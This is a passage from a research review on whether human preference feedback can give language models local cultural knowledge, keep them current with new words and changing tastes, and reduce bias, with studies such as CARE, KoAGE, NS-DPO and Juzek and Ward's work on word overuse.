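CARE also did better than general-topic preference data, although the largest general datasets had about three times as many comparisons in Arabic, 17 times as many in Japanese and 1.3 times as many in Chinese. With DPO, CARE gave the best score in ten of the twelve combinations of model and culture. Its training and test questions came from the same collection, which gave it an advantage besides local judgement. But the tuned models also mostly improved on two outside tests of cultural knowledge, BLEnD and INCLUDE, except on INCLUDE's Arabic questions.

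Some of the improvement did not depend on judgements about the local culture. CARE raised Llama's score on Chinese questions from 3.78 to 4.88, but MAPO, which ranks a model's own answers with a translation program instead of raters, raised it to 4.75. Comparisons in Chinese about other countries raised it to 4.69. Llama may simply have learned to answer better in Chinese on any subject. In Arabic, however, comparisons about other countries lowered Llama's score from 3.30 to 2.98, so local content seems to have mattered there.

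A simple instruction sometimes raised scores more than tuning did. Telling the original Qwen to answer as a native Chinese person raised its Chinese score from 7.28 to 7.94, but the same kind of instruction lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07. Training Qwen to imitate the human reference answers cut its Chinese score to 5.40.

CARE had nine raters, compared with PRISM's 1,500. But people who share a custom mostly agree about it, and when preferences vary little, a few knowledgeable raters can represent many. CARE is therefore evidence for choosing raters who know the culture over just recruiting more raters. The evidence would be stronger if Guo and colleagues had also asked outsiders, or a larger group of local people, to rate the same answers. The raters were also not typical of local people, since the Chinese and Arab raters were university students and the Japanese raters were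 graduates who had lived abroad.

### Feedback cannot replace missing text

Guo and colleagues conclude that feedback strengthens models that already know a culture and does little for those that don't. Mistral fits this pattern, and its score on Chinese entities even fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Llama doesn't, since it started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model. Across all twelve combinations, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1. But models that start near the top have less room to improve, which could hide a real advantage from already knowing the culture.

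A better test uses the same feedback to train versions of a model with different amounts of knowledge. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with extra training on Japanese text. The table shows their scores on CARE's Japanese questions.

| Model | Original | CARE only | Extra Japanese training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma2-9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
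| Mistral-7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Mistral gained almost nothing from CARE before the extra Japanese training but 0.40 points after it, as the theory predicts. Llama and Gemma, however, gained slightly less from CARE after the extra training than before. The clearest result is that the extra Japanese text raised scores far more (1.1 to 3.1 points) than CARE's feedback then did (0.1 to 0.4 points).

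People from cultures with little writing online can rate a model's answers, but their ratings can't supply most of what the model has never read. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) makes the same argument in its subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". These communities would probably gain more from collecting text first and rating answers afterwards.

In 2026, Liang and colleagues retested CARE's Arabic data alongside their own much larger set of AI-written comparisons, using DPO to tune Jais, a model built for Arabic. GPT-4o rated the cultural appropriateness of Jais's Arabic answers at 3.40 out of 5 before tuning, 4.24 after tuning on the larger dataset and 3.36 after tuning on CARE. CARE helped more on multiple-choice questions in Arabic about customs in the 22 Arab League countries, raising accuracy from 39.4% to 45.6%, while the larger dataset raised it only to 40.2%. Qwen's accuracy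 hardly changed with either dataset. A model can evidently learn to write answers that an AI judge rates as appropriate without getting much better at telling one country's customs from another's.

### Harms that outsiders miss

Feedback about harm also needs local knowledge. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, an early study, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw out harmful answers. The writers labelled each harm as global, if people anywhere would recognise it, or local. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asked why the Badjao should not be educated. The harm is clearer to someone who knows that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. The writers labelled 34% of the 7,419 prompts local, with shares from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

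A language model reworded 100 of the prompts in each language, two models answered them, and GPT-4, rather than native speakers, picked the better answer. The researchers then tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages. According to GPT-4's ratings, fine-tuning followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 60% on local prompts and 64% on global ones. When the safety data contained only local prompts, the cuts were 71% and 78%. Harmful answers to local prompts in French increased, which the researchers could not explain.

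Native speakers also judged a sample of the answers. They rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%. After tuning, the figures fell to 30.5% and 14.4%. The training worked, but people still found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did. The published rates of agreement imply that GPT-4 missed more than half of the answers that people considered harmful. Since GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, the tuned model had little chance to learn about harms that GPT-4 failed to detect. The problem extends beyond GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a test in 28 languages in which AI judges struggled with harm that depended on context, such as microaggressions.

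Later projects have mostly used native speakers to build tests rather than to tune models. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), for example, three Bengali-speaking volunteers rated material for Bangladesh. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice local taboos in ten countries. In South Korea, writing someone's name in red ink can give offence. Language models proposed the taboos and wrote the scenarios, and two native speakers per country chose which to keep. The researchers asked models about each taboo directly, then hid it in a longer request about something else.

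Ten leading models from early 2026 or earlier recognised 83.2% of the taboos when asked directly, but only 49.9% when the taboo was a passing detail. Recognition of taboos in passing details ranged from 69.5% for the United States to 37.7% for India. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with human judges 87.6% of the time. Models built for a particular country did worse, and most mentioned fewer than 15% of the taboos included as passing details. Some also had trouble following the requests.

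Feedback might close the gap between 83.2% and 49.9%, because the models already have most of the knowledge and a local rater could reward answers that use it unprompted. Choi and colleagues did not tune any models to test this.

### Comparing a model's opinions with a country's

To compare opinions, researchers usually put questions from the World Values Survey to a model and check its answers against a country's. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions and survey data from 66 countries. They asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option, then scored the match:

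score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of percentages must shift along the scale to become the other. Suppose 50% of a country's people strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 15% disagree and 5% strongly disagree, while a model gives 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The running totals after the first three options are 50%, 80% and 95% for the country, and 20%, 60% and 90% for the model. The gaps of 30, 20 and 5 points add up to a W of 0.55, so the score is 1 − 0.55/3, or 0.82. The score looks high even though the model put strong agreement at 20% instead of 50%.

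*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of people on the agreeing side of each question. In the example, that would be 80% for the country and 60% for the model. This is easier to interpret but ignores how strongly people agree. Both measures also assume that a question means the same thing in every country, which some scholars doubt.

Liu and colleagues refer to seven models but report results for eight. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) best and Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) worst. The researchers also compared the average of all countries' answers with each country's answers. That average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Three of the models, including GPT-3.5, did not beat it for any country.

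The model had to give percentages based on its "understanding of how humans may respond", so these scores reflect its predictions about people more than its own opinions. A high score for the United States means that the model's predictions for people in general resemble Americans' answers. It does not show what the model would say to a user who asked for advice about marriage or religion.

### The language of the question

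The language of the prompt affected the models' scores. The table gives the eight models' average scores for two of the ten countries in this part of the study.

| Instructions | China: in English | China: in Chinese | Germany: in English | Germany: in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
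| The same, with five real survey results | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Writing to the model in Chinese helped about as much as telling it in English to answer as a Chinese person, and doing both helped more. Using the local language improved the match in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and instructions. It helped less for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, perhaps because a Spanish prompt produces an average for the whole Spanish-speaking world.

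By contrast, *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish worsened the match with local values in nearly all of 26 models, including models specialised in Arabic. Most of the models were generally weaker in those languages, which could explain the result. Liu and colleagues used eight languages that all have plenty of text online, such as German, Japanese and Russian. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as neutral on political topics also shifts with the language. The difference between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to the next, so no language had a fixed political lean.

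### Does feedback change a model's opinions?

All the models that Liu and colleagues tested had already gone through later training, so the results don't show what feedback contributed. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They had models answer survey questions as people of a given country, age, education and so on, and compared the results with real answers from 59 countries. The models were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries. Preference tuning didn't consistently improve average accuracy or make accuracy more even across countries, though human-rated data generally preserved accuracy better than AI-rated data.

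This test, too, measures how well a model can predict opinions when told who holds them. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing how native raters affect a model's values. Tuning on Community Alignment brought a model closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. Neither result rules out that feedback collected specifically to shift a model's opinions could do so. Developers would first have to decide whether they want that, since a model that adopted a country's majority view on religion or the role of women would suit many of that country's citizens badly.

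### Countries, languages and translated judgements

All this work treats a country or a language as a culture, but a language is often too broad a category for describing customs. Liang and colleagues record that Saudi Arabia and Libya prohibit alcohol while Lebanon is comparatively liberal, and that holding hands in public is acceptable in Lebanon but not in Syria. CARE's two Arab raters could hardly know the customs of every Arab country. A country can also be too broad, yet only 101 of CARE's 3,490 questions concern anything smaller, and seven of those are in Arabic. IndoSafety, a test described in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), goes further by covering formal and colloquial Indonesian, three regional languages, and risks specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism.

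Country is a more useful category for opinions than critics suggest. Jian and colleagues found that it separated people's survey answers better than any other grouping they examined. Responses from the five countries in the survey behind Community Alignment were much alike, but that survey used everyday requests, while the World Values Survey covers subjects such as religion and politics.

A model can match survey answers without understanding a culture. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how far apart models place 43 countries internally. These distances correlated with differences in survey answers at 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance. The paper cautions that this shows agreement with one measure, not with culture in general. Oh and colleagues, who built reward models for individual countries, say that identifying authentic cultural values would take ethnographic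 research.

If Americans prefer one of two wedding toasts and a program translates both into Arabic, the preference still reflects American taste. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that harms can also change meaning in translation, so that safety systems miss them. Yet developers of multilingual safety filters still rely heavily on machine-translated English data.

Material written in English can mislead in the same way, even before translation. Liang and colleagues took the customs in their dataset partly from travel blogs and embassies' advice to visitors. Forty annotators, nearly all living in their native countries, checked the test comparisons and rejected 15% of the English ones. The training comparisons did not go through this check, so a similar share may be wrong.

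Translated answers can be clumsy too. Aakanksha and colleagues translated answers that had won comparisons in English and compared them with new ones a model wrote directly in each language. GPT-4 preferred the new answers about 70% of the time in most languages. The new answers may also have come from a better model, so clumsy translation may be only part of the explanation.

Native feedback may not always be better. Guo and colleagues tried three general datasets in Chinese. One had prompts and answers originally in Chinese, which people had rated. The other two were machine-translated from English, and their preferences did not come from people. On Chinese culture, the translated UltraFeedback gave better results than the native dataset for three of the four models, though it had about 50% more comparisons. The other translated dataset did so for two. None of the three was about culture,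 and CARE gave better results than all of them for every model except Mistral. The content that raters judge may therefore matter as much as where they come from.

Outsiders also write down things that locals don't think to mention. When the same researchers searched Google for answers to CARE's questions, they found better material on proverbs, opinions and cultural entities by searching in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but better material on manners and everyday commonsense by searching in English.

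## Can feedback keep a model up to date with changing usage?

Usage changes in three ways, and each poses a different problem for feedback. People coin new words, such as the Korean *hokangseu*, which combines "hotel" with the French "vacance" and means a holiday spent in a nearby hotel. They give old words new meanings, as when a teenager calls a mediocre film "mid". They also change their minds about answers they have always understood, so a joke that pleased most raters in 2020 may be irritating in 2026.

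The training cutoff limits what a model can know about new words and new meanings. A model needs no new vocabulary to match changed preferences, but a developer who keeps training on old comparisons will reproduce the old preferences. Researchers have measured in some detail how well models know new words, but have studied new meanings much less. No published study seems to have tested whether a crowd's votes can teach a model new words or new meanings.

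### New Korean words and the training cutoff

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 Korean coinages and estimated the year each first appeared. About 70% came from lexicographers' books. The researchers found the rest by using a program to search news, chat, video comments and other text, and language models to filter the results. A Korean-language expert checked 200 of the automatically collected words and accepted 95.5% as coinages.

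The researchers then gave words from 2020 or later to 21 models with cutoffs between 2021 and 2026, and asked for one-sentence definitions. An AI judge compared these with reference definitions. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of later ones. For the eight open models, the averages were 11.1% and 1.1%. Some of the correct definitions of later words may have been good guesses, since the parts of a word can reveal its meaning.

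In an analysis of five models, each could also define only 13–30% of the words from the year of its own cutoff. A cutoff can fall early in a year, so some of those words would have appeared too late for the model to learn. But new words also take time to spread. In the researchers' text collection, words no more than a year old at a model's cutoff had appeared in a median of six documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. Accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points with each year of a word's age, even after the researchers controlled for its number of mentions. A model's knowledge of usage therefore seems to lag behind its official cutoff.

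*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses with 1,785 newly coined words from Korean newspapers. Average scores for nine models were around 30–50 out of 100 on most tasks, even though most of the models came out after many of the words had appeared. The researchers suggest that the scores were low partly because the words are rare.

### Supplying examples instead of retraining

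Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a model sees a new word in use. The table shows how often three recent models correctly defined words that emerged after their training cutoffs. Each row covers only 46 to 55 words.

| Model | Word alone | With one example sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

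Across the 13 commercial models, one example sentence raised average accuracy on post-cutoff words from 11.1% to 31.2%. The two figures cover slightly different sets of words, because some words lacked a suitable sentence. In a cleaner comparison, limited to post-cutoff words that a model could not define from the word alone, the commercial models defined 25.8% when given one sentence. The AI judge was less reliable when models had an example, agreeing with a human rater 72% of the time instead of 91%.

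Choosing the right word was much easier than defining it. When commercial models filled a gap in a sentence with one of four expressions, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time for words that appeared after their cutoffs.

An example sentence works at once and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so it won't help in the next conversation unless the product stores it. Retraining on newer text has a lasting effect and lets a model use the word unprompted, though it takes longer and may still leave rare words poorly learned. Kim and colleagues conclude that models need continual training on new words to keep up. Web search helps in the meantime, but of the 46 words that were too recent for all three models in the table, nine were missed by every model even with search.

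Feedback could help a model use these sources well. If a model presents a guess about an unfamiliar word as fact in one answer and looks the word up in another, a rater can reward the second answer. This training doesn't require the model to have learned the word beforehand. Kim and colleagues did not test it.

Informal words would benefit most from such help. Commercial models given only the word correctly defined 37% of institutional terms, such as names for policies, but 27% of colloquial words. Half of the colloquial words were blends or abbreviations, which leave out parts of the words they come from. Adding an example sentence raised accuracy by 20–21 percentage points for colloquial and pop-culture words, compared with 13 for institutional terms.

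### Slang that models recognise but do not produce

Models also recognise English slang better than they produce it. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models on 313 Australian and 64 Indian expressions, including "prepone", by removing each expression from a sentence and asking the models to fill the gap. They produced the exact expression about 2% of the time, or 4% when told to use slang from the right country. When given four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Here they did better on Indian slang (54%) than on Australian slang (44%).

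The 2% figure understates the models' ability, because several expressions may fit the same gap. A model that answered with another Australian exclamation instead of "far out" would score zero. Native speakers examined 120 of one model's worst answers and found that the answers often matched the tone or topic but used a more general expression instead of the slang. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so leading models would probably do better.

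This makes crowd feedback harder to use, because raters will seldom see good slang to vote for. If the developer prompted the model for slang when generating the candidate answers, training on comparisons might teach the model to use slang it already understands. Dilsiz and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train any models.

### Dictionaries written by crowds

People who know new words can also record them in volunteer-written online dictionaries. Dilsiz and colleagues began with 3,480 expressions from Wiktionary and took their definitions and examples from Urban Dictionary. One native speaker from each country then checked the entries and removed 3,103 of them (89%) as irrelevant or incorrect. A second checker might have kept more. Even so, a developer who trained a model on the original list would have taught it many entries that a native speaker did not recognise as correct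 local slang.

The Greek site slang.gr shows how such a dictionary can also fall out of date. Papadakos, Papantoniou and Plexousakis (2026), in *slang.gr as a Large-Scale Crowdsourced Resource for Non-Standard Greek*, describe 28,384 definitions of 24,555 terms, written since 2006. Contributors added 6,949 definitions in 2009, 53 in 2020 and 303 in 2025. A model trained on the site would learn much more about the slang of the late 2000s than about what young Greeks say now.

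The site also depends heavily on a few people. One user wrote 2,554 of the definitions, and 90.5% of the terms have definitions from only one user each. Administrators have banned four of the ten most prolific contributors. Users have applied the tag "insult" 2,209 times and "sexist" 1,713 times, so a developer would have to decide which entries a model should only be able to interpret and which it may also use.

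A dictionary like this can still supply words that would not appear in the model outputs shown to raters. Papadakos and colleagues suggest using the site to study informal language in AI, but they did not train a model on it.

### Old words with new meanings

KoAGE leaves out new meanings because they are hard to date. A program can search for the first appearance of a new word, but someone has to read the sentences to find out when "mid" began to mean mediocre. A model's mistakes can also be harder to notice with a new meaning than with a new word, because the model may confidently apply the old meaning.

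When language models invent slang, they seem to reuse existing words less often than people do. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared slang invented by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. The human slang was split fairly evenly between new words and existing words with new senses, but both models produced far more new words when they were free to choose. If a developer used these models to write slangy candidate answers, raters would therefore see relatively few existing words with new senses, even though this is one of the main ways usage changes.

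Sex and profanity were prominent in people's slang, while the models' slang tended to be about cheerful, abstract ideas such as energy and excitement. Wu and Sun suggest that preference tuning may have steered the models away from anything offensive, but they did not compare the models before and after tuning. If they are right, feedback that makes a model more polite could also make it worse at slang.

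### Could votes teach a model a word?

The closest thing to a direct test uses an invented word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how to add a word to a model's vocabulary and teach its meaning through comparisons between answers. One prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe and uses the new word to request at least 600 words. The preferred answer is at least that long, and the rejected one is shorter. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, so that the word comes to mean whatever best explains the preferences.

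This shows how comparisons can convey a word's meaning, but the researchers chose the meaning in advance, and anyone can check the length of an answer. Real slang rarely has such a precise definition, and raters may disagree about what it means. The word also appears only in the prompt, so the method teaches a model to understand a word but not necessarily to use it.

Understanding is probably the easier goal for crowd feedback. If a user writes a message containing a new word, the raters need only one candidate answer that interprets it correctly. In KoAGE, commercial models defined 25.8% of previously unknown recent words after seeing one sentence. If every word were equally difficult and each answer were an independent attempt, at least one answer in four would be right

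1 − (1 − 0.258)⁴ = 70%

of the time. The true figure would be lower, because some words are consistently harder and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Still, raters would often have a correct interpretation to choose.

Raters would have fewer chances to reward a new word in the model's own writing. Kim and colleagues gave commercial models the parts that Koreans had combined to form words the models did not know. Even with this help, the models produced the actual word only 37% of the time, and an ordinary user's question would rarely include the parts.

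### Giving old comparisons less weight

Changed preferences are a better match for preference tuning, because a model may already be able to write the answers that people now want. The difficulty is that ordinary DPO treats a vote from five years ago exactly like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version called NS-DPO (the letters stand for "non-stationary"). It multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by

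weight = γ^age

Here age is the number of time steps between a comparison and the most recent ones. The developer chooses γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, one of the values Son and colleagues used, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those 10 steps older have 0.60, and those 50 steps older have 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Suppose a developer has collected the same number of comparisons at each of 100 steps. Raters always preferred answer A during the first 80 steps and B during the last 20. Ordinary DPO would treat this as an 80% vote for A. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps have about 65% of the total weight, so B wins. If the change had come only ten steps ago, B would have about 40% of the weight and would lose. A smaller γ would respond faster but would rely on fewer comparisons, making the result more sensitive to chance.

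Son and colleagues simulated the changes in preference. In one experiment, two existing reward models supplied the votes, with the second replacing the first partway through. In another, they used data on opinions about global issues to shift the preferences gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and measured how often it ranked pairs of answers according to the latest preferences. In the country experiment, the model ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly when tuned with NS-DPO, compared with about 55% with ordinary DPO. After sudden, recent changes that affected most of the comparisons, the advantage of NS-DPO reached 20 percentage points. When preferences did not change, the two methods did about equally well.

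The results show that the method can follow a change that researchers have built into the data, but not how quickly real raters' preferences change or which ones do. A single γ discounts every old comparison equally, including those about arithmetic or table manners that are still valid.

Many feedback datasets also cover too short a period to show such changes. PRISM's raters, for example, gave all their scores within one month. A long-running arena such as compar:IA could eventually record a shift in votes, but its visitors are anonymous, so an increase in student users could look like a change in everyone's tastes.

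### Changed minds and noisy answers

People also give inconsistent answers when usage has had no time to change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They judged 60 pairs in each session, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

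On average, people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when some facts favoured each. People who considered more facts also changed their answers more often.

This inconsistency made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants by how often they changed their answers and by how much their apparent decision rules shifted between sessions. They then compared the error rates of AI models trained on the participants' choices. Error rates were higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both, by 5 percentage points when one model was trained on everybody's choices and by 16 points when each person had a separate model. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time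 passed after training.

The right response depends on why people changed their votes. If someone has thought about the question and reached a new view, the developer should give her recent votes more weight, using a method like NS-DPO. If she was tired or found the choice nearly even, the developer should average her old and new votes, because discarding the old ones would only add noise. Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they had settled on what mattered or because they were bored. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

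The study covered at most two weeks, and choosing between patients is very different from choosing between chatbot answers. But it suggests that anyone measuring changes in taste should allow for short-term inconsistency. If raters reverse 15% of their votes within a week, a similar share of reversals after a year is not evidence that their preferences have changed.

### Raters' tastes and the model's vocabulary

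Feedback may also change usage. After ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that words such as "delve" and "intricate" were suddenly common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that became much more frequent in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. One popular theory was that raters in countries such as Nigeria had rewarded words common in their own English. The researchers found no sign of this in collections of text from different varieties of English, though most had only about a million words.

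They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Among the other abstracts, they very slightly preferred those with the words, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study's design may partly explain these results, since ChatGPT had to include the chosen words whether or not they suited the text.

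For a larger study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that a small Llama model used more after its later training than before. The verb "underscore", for example, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words. The researchers then had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that used many of these words and one that used few. They excluded "delve" and other notorious examples.

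The researchers recruited 400 people from the Global South through Prolific, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that gives feedback to AI companies. They excluded 46.8% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants preferred the version with more AI-favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant difference, but their main test treats all 4,039 votes as independent, although each person cast about 19 of them. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, and gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but it compares the 52.4% with zero when it should compare it with 50%. The result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

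### How tuning could enlarge a small lean

Tuning could amplify even this small a preference, just as it can turn a 70/30 vote into near-unanimity. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 52.4% to 47.6% split into a reward gap of 0.096. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the preferred version by exp(0.096/β), where β is the drift penalty. The following figures are illustrative because Juzek and Ward did not train a model on the votes.

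| β | Odds multiplied by | Share if the version starts at 50% | Share if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 54.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 6.5% |

At β = 0.1, the value that Son and colleagues used, a barely noticeable preference would produce a clear habit. But it would not fully explain the change in Llama's vocabulary. The use of "underscore" rose 29-fold, while the formula gives at most a 2.6-fold increase at that β, and the measured preference was for whole passages containing many favoured words. The rest might come from a weaker penalty, repeated rounds of tuning, stronger preferences among Meta's own raters, or another part of the training. The two versions of Llama also differed in instruction training and safety work, though Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most likely cause.

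The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only English and one family of models, and that the paired abstracts may have differed in style as well as vocabulary. They could not reproduce the conditions in which AI companies' raters work. They also do not know whether participants favoured the words because of the participants' age or region, or because of the task. For example, someone skimming an unfamiliar medical abstract might treat an elaborate word as a sign of quality.

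*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research that found abrupt increases in the spoken use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" after ChatGPT's release, in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. A separate analysis found the same pattern in unscripted podcast speech. Most of the 21 words in Juzek and Ward's earlier study were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so AI may have sped up a change that was under way.

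Future models will learn from some of this speech and writing, which could reinforce the habit, but raters may also tire of it. In the 2025 experiment, people chose the version rich in favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. If readers now take such words as a sign of AI, votes from before ChatGPT's release could train a model to match preferences that people no longer have. Nobody seems to have asked the same raters about these words before and after they became common.

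## Does a more varied crowd reduce bias?

A more varied crowd changes whose preferences a model learns. Whether it also makes the model less biased depends on which of at least four meanings of "bias" people have in mind.

| Kind of bias | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance | A model solves fewer problems when the question is in Nigerian English | Accuracy on the same task for different groups |
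| Stereotypes | A model assumes that the grandfather in a story, not the grandson, can't use a phone | Questions that the text leaves open, or the traits a model links to a speaker |
| One-sided opinions | A model's views match Americans' better than Jordanians' | Comparison with survey answers |
| Unequal reward scores | A reward model scores a reply lower when the country named in it is in Africa | Scores for replies that differ in one detail |

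A model can improve in one respect and not in another. For example, a model that learns to decline political questions will express fewer one-sided opinions, but it won't understand Nigerian English any better.

A direct test would use several copies of one model, with the same prompts, candidate answers and number of comparisons for each. A uniform crowd would judge the answers for some copies, and an equally large but more varied crowd would judge them for the others. Researchers would tune all the copies in the same way and measure all four kinds of bias. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the evidence comes from studies that do part of it.

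Biased comparisons can make a model biased. In *BA-DPO* (2026), the starting models signed their answers with names from each group equally often, so any bias after tuning had to come from the comparisons. Ordinary DPO learned the bias in every model and setting tested, and an adjusted version removed most of it. The researchers know of no public dataset that has both identified raters and answers marked by gender or race. Without one, it is hard to tell how often real crowds introduce this kind of bias.

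### Models tuned on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

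Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages describe odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of white participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

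Other questions may divide groups less. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios. Overall, raters from different demographic groups were similarly likely to choose actions that showed a given trait.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven models on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers. The table shows the average difference across the seven models.

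| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on liberals' ratings, against conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Tuned on white raters' ratings, against Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Tuned on women's ratings, against men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives these effects as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points. Each answer was classed as emotionally aware or not, so the first effect means about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Toxicity was scored on a scale, and the models tuned on women's ratings had a slightly lower average toxicity score. Tuning on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and tuning on liberal or white raters' emotional awareness ratings did not significantly change toxicity.

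The results show that the choice of raters can affect a model, but they do not show that a varied crowd makes it less biased, because each model learned from only one group. A mixed crowd would probably produce a model somewhere between the two, so adding Black raters to an all-white crowd might lower the emotional awareness score. A lower score could mean that the model is worse, or that GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness differently from Black raters. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but the researchers did not ask members of each group whether they preferred the model tuned on their group's ratings.

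People within each group also often disagreed, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Each participant saw only five answers drawn at random, so the groups judged partly different answers, and the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. All seven models were "uncensored" versions with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A commercial chatbot that already avoids most toxic language would have less room to change.

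### How much does disagreement help?

The way the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. They tried five methods of handling disagreement among raters and compared the tuned models with the untuned ones.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
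| One person's rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, a difference of 0.084 on a scale of 0 to 1. The paper reports changes but not the models' starting scores, so it is unclear what proportion of the toxicity either method removed.

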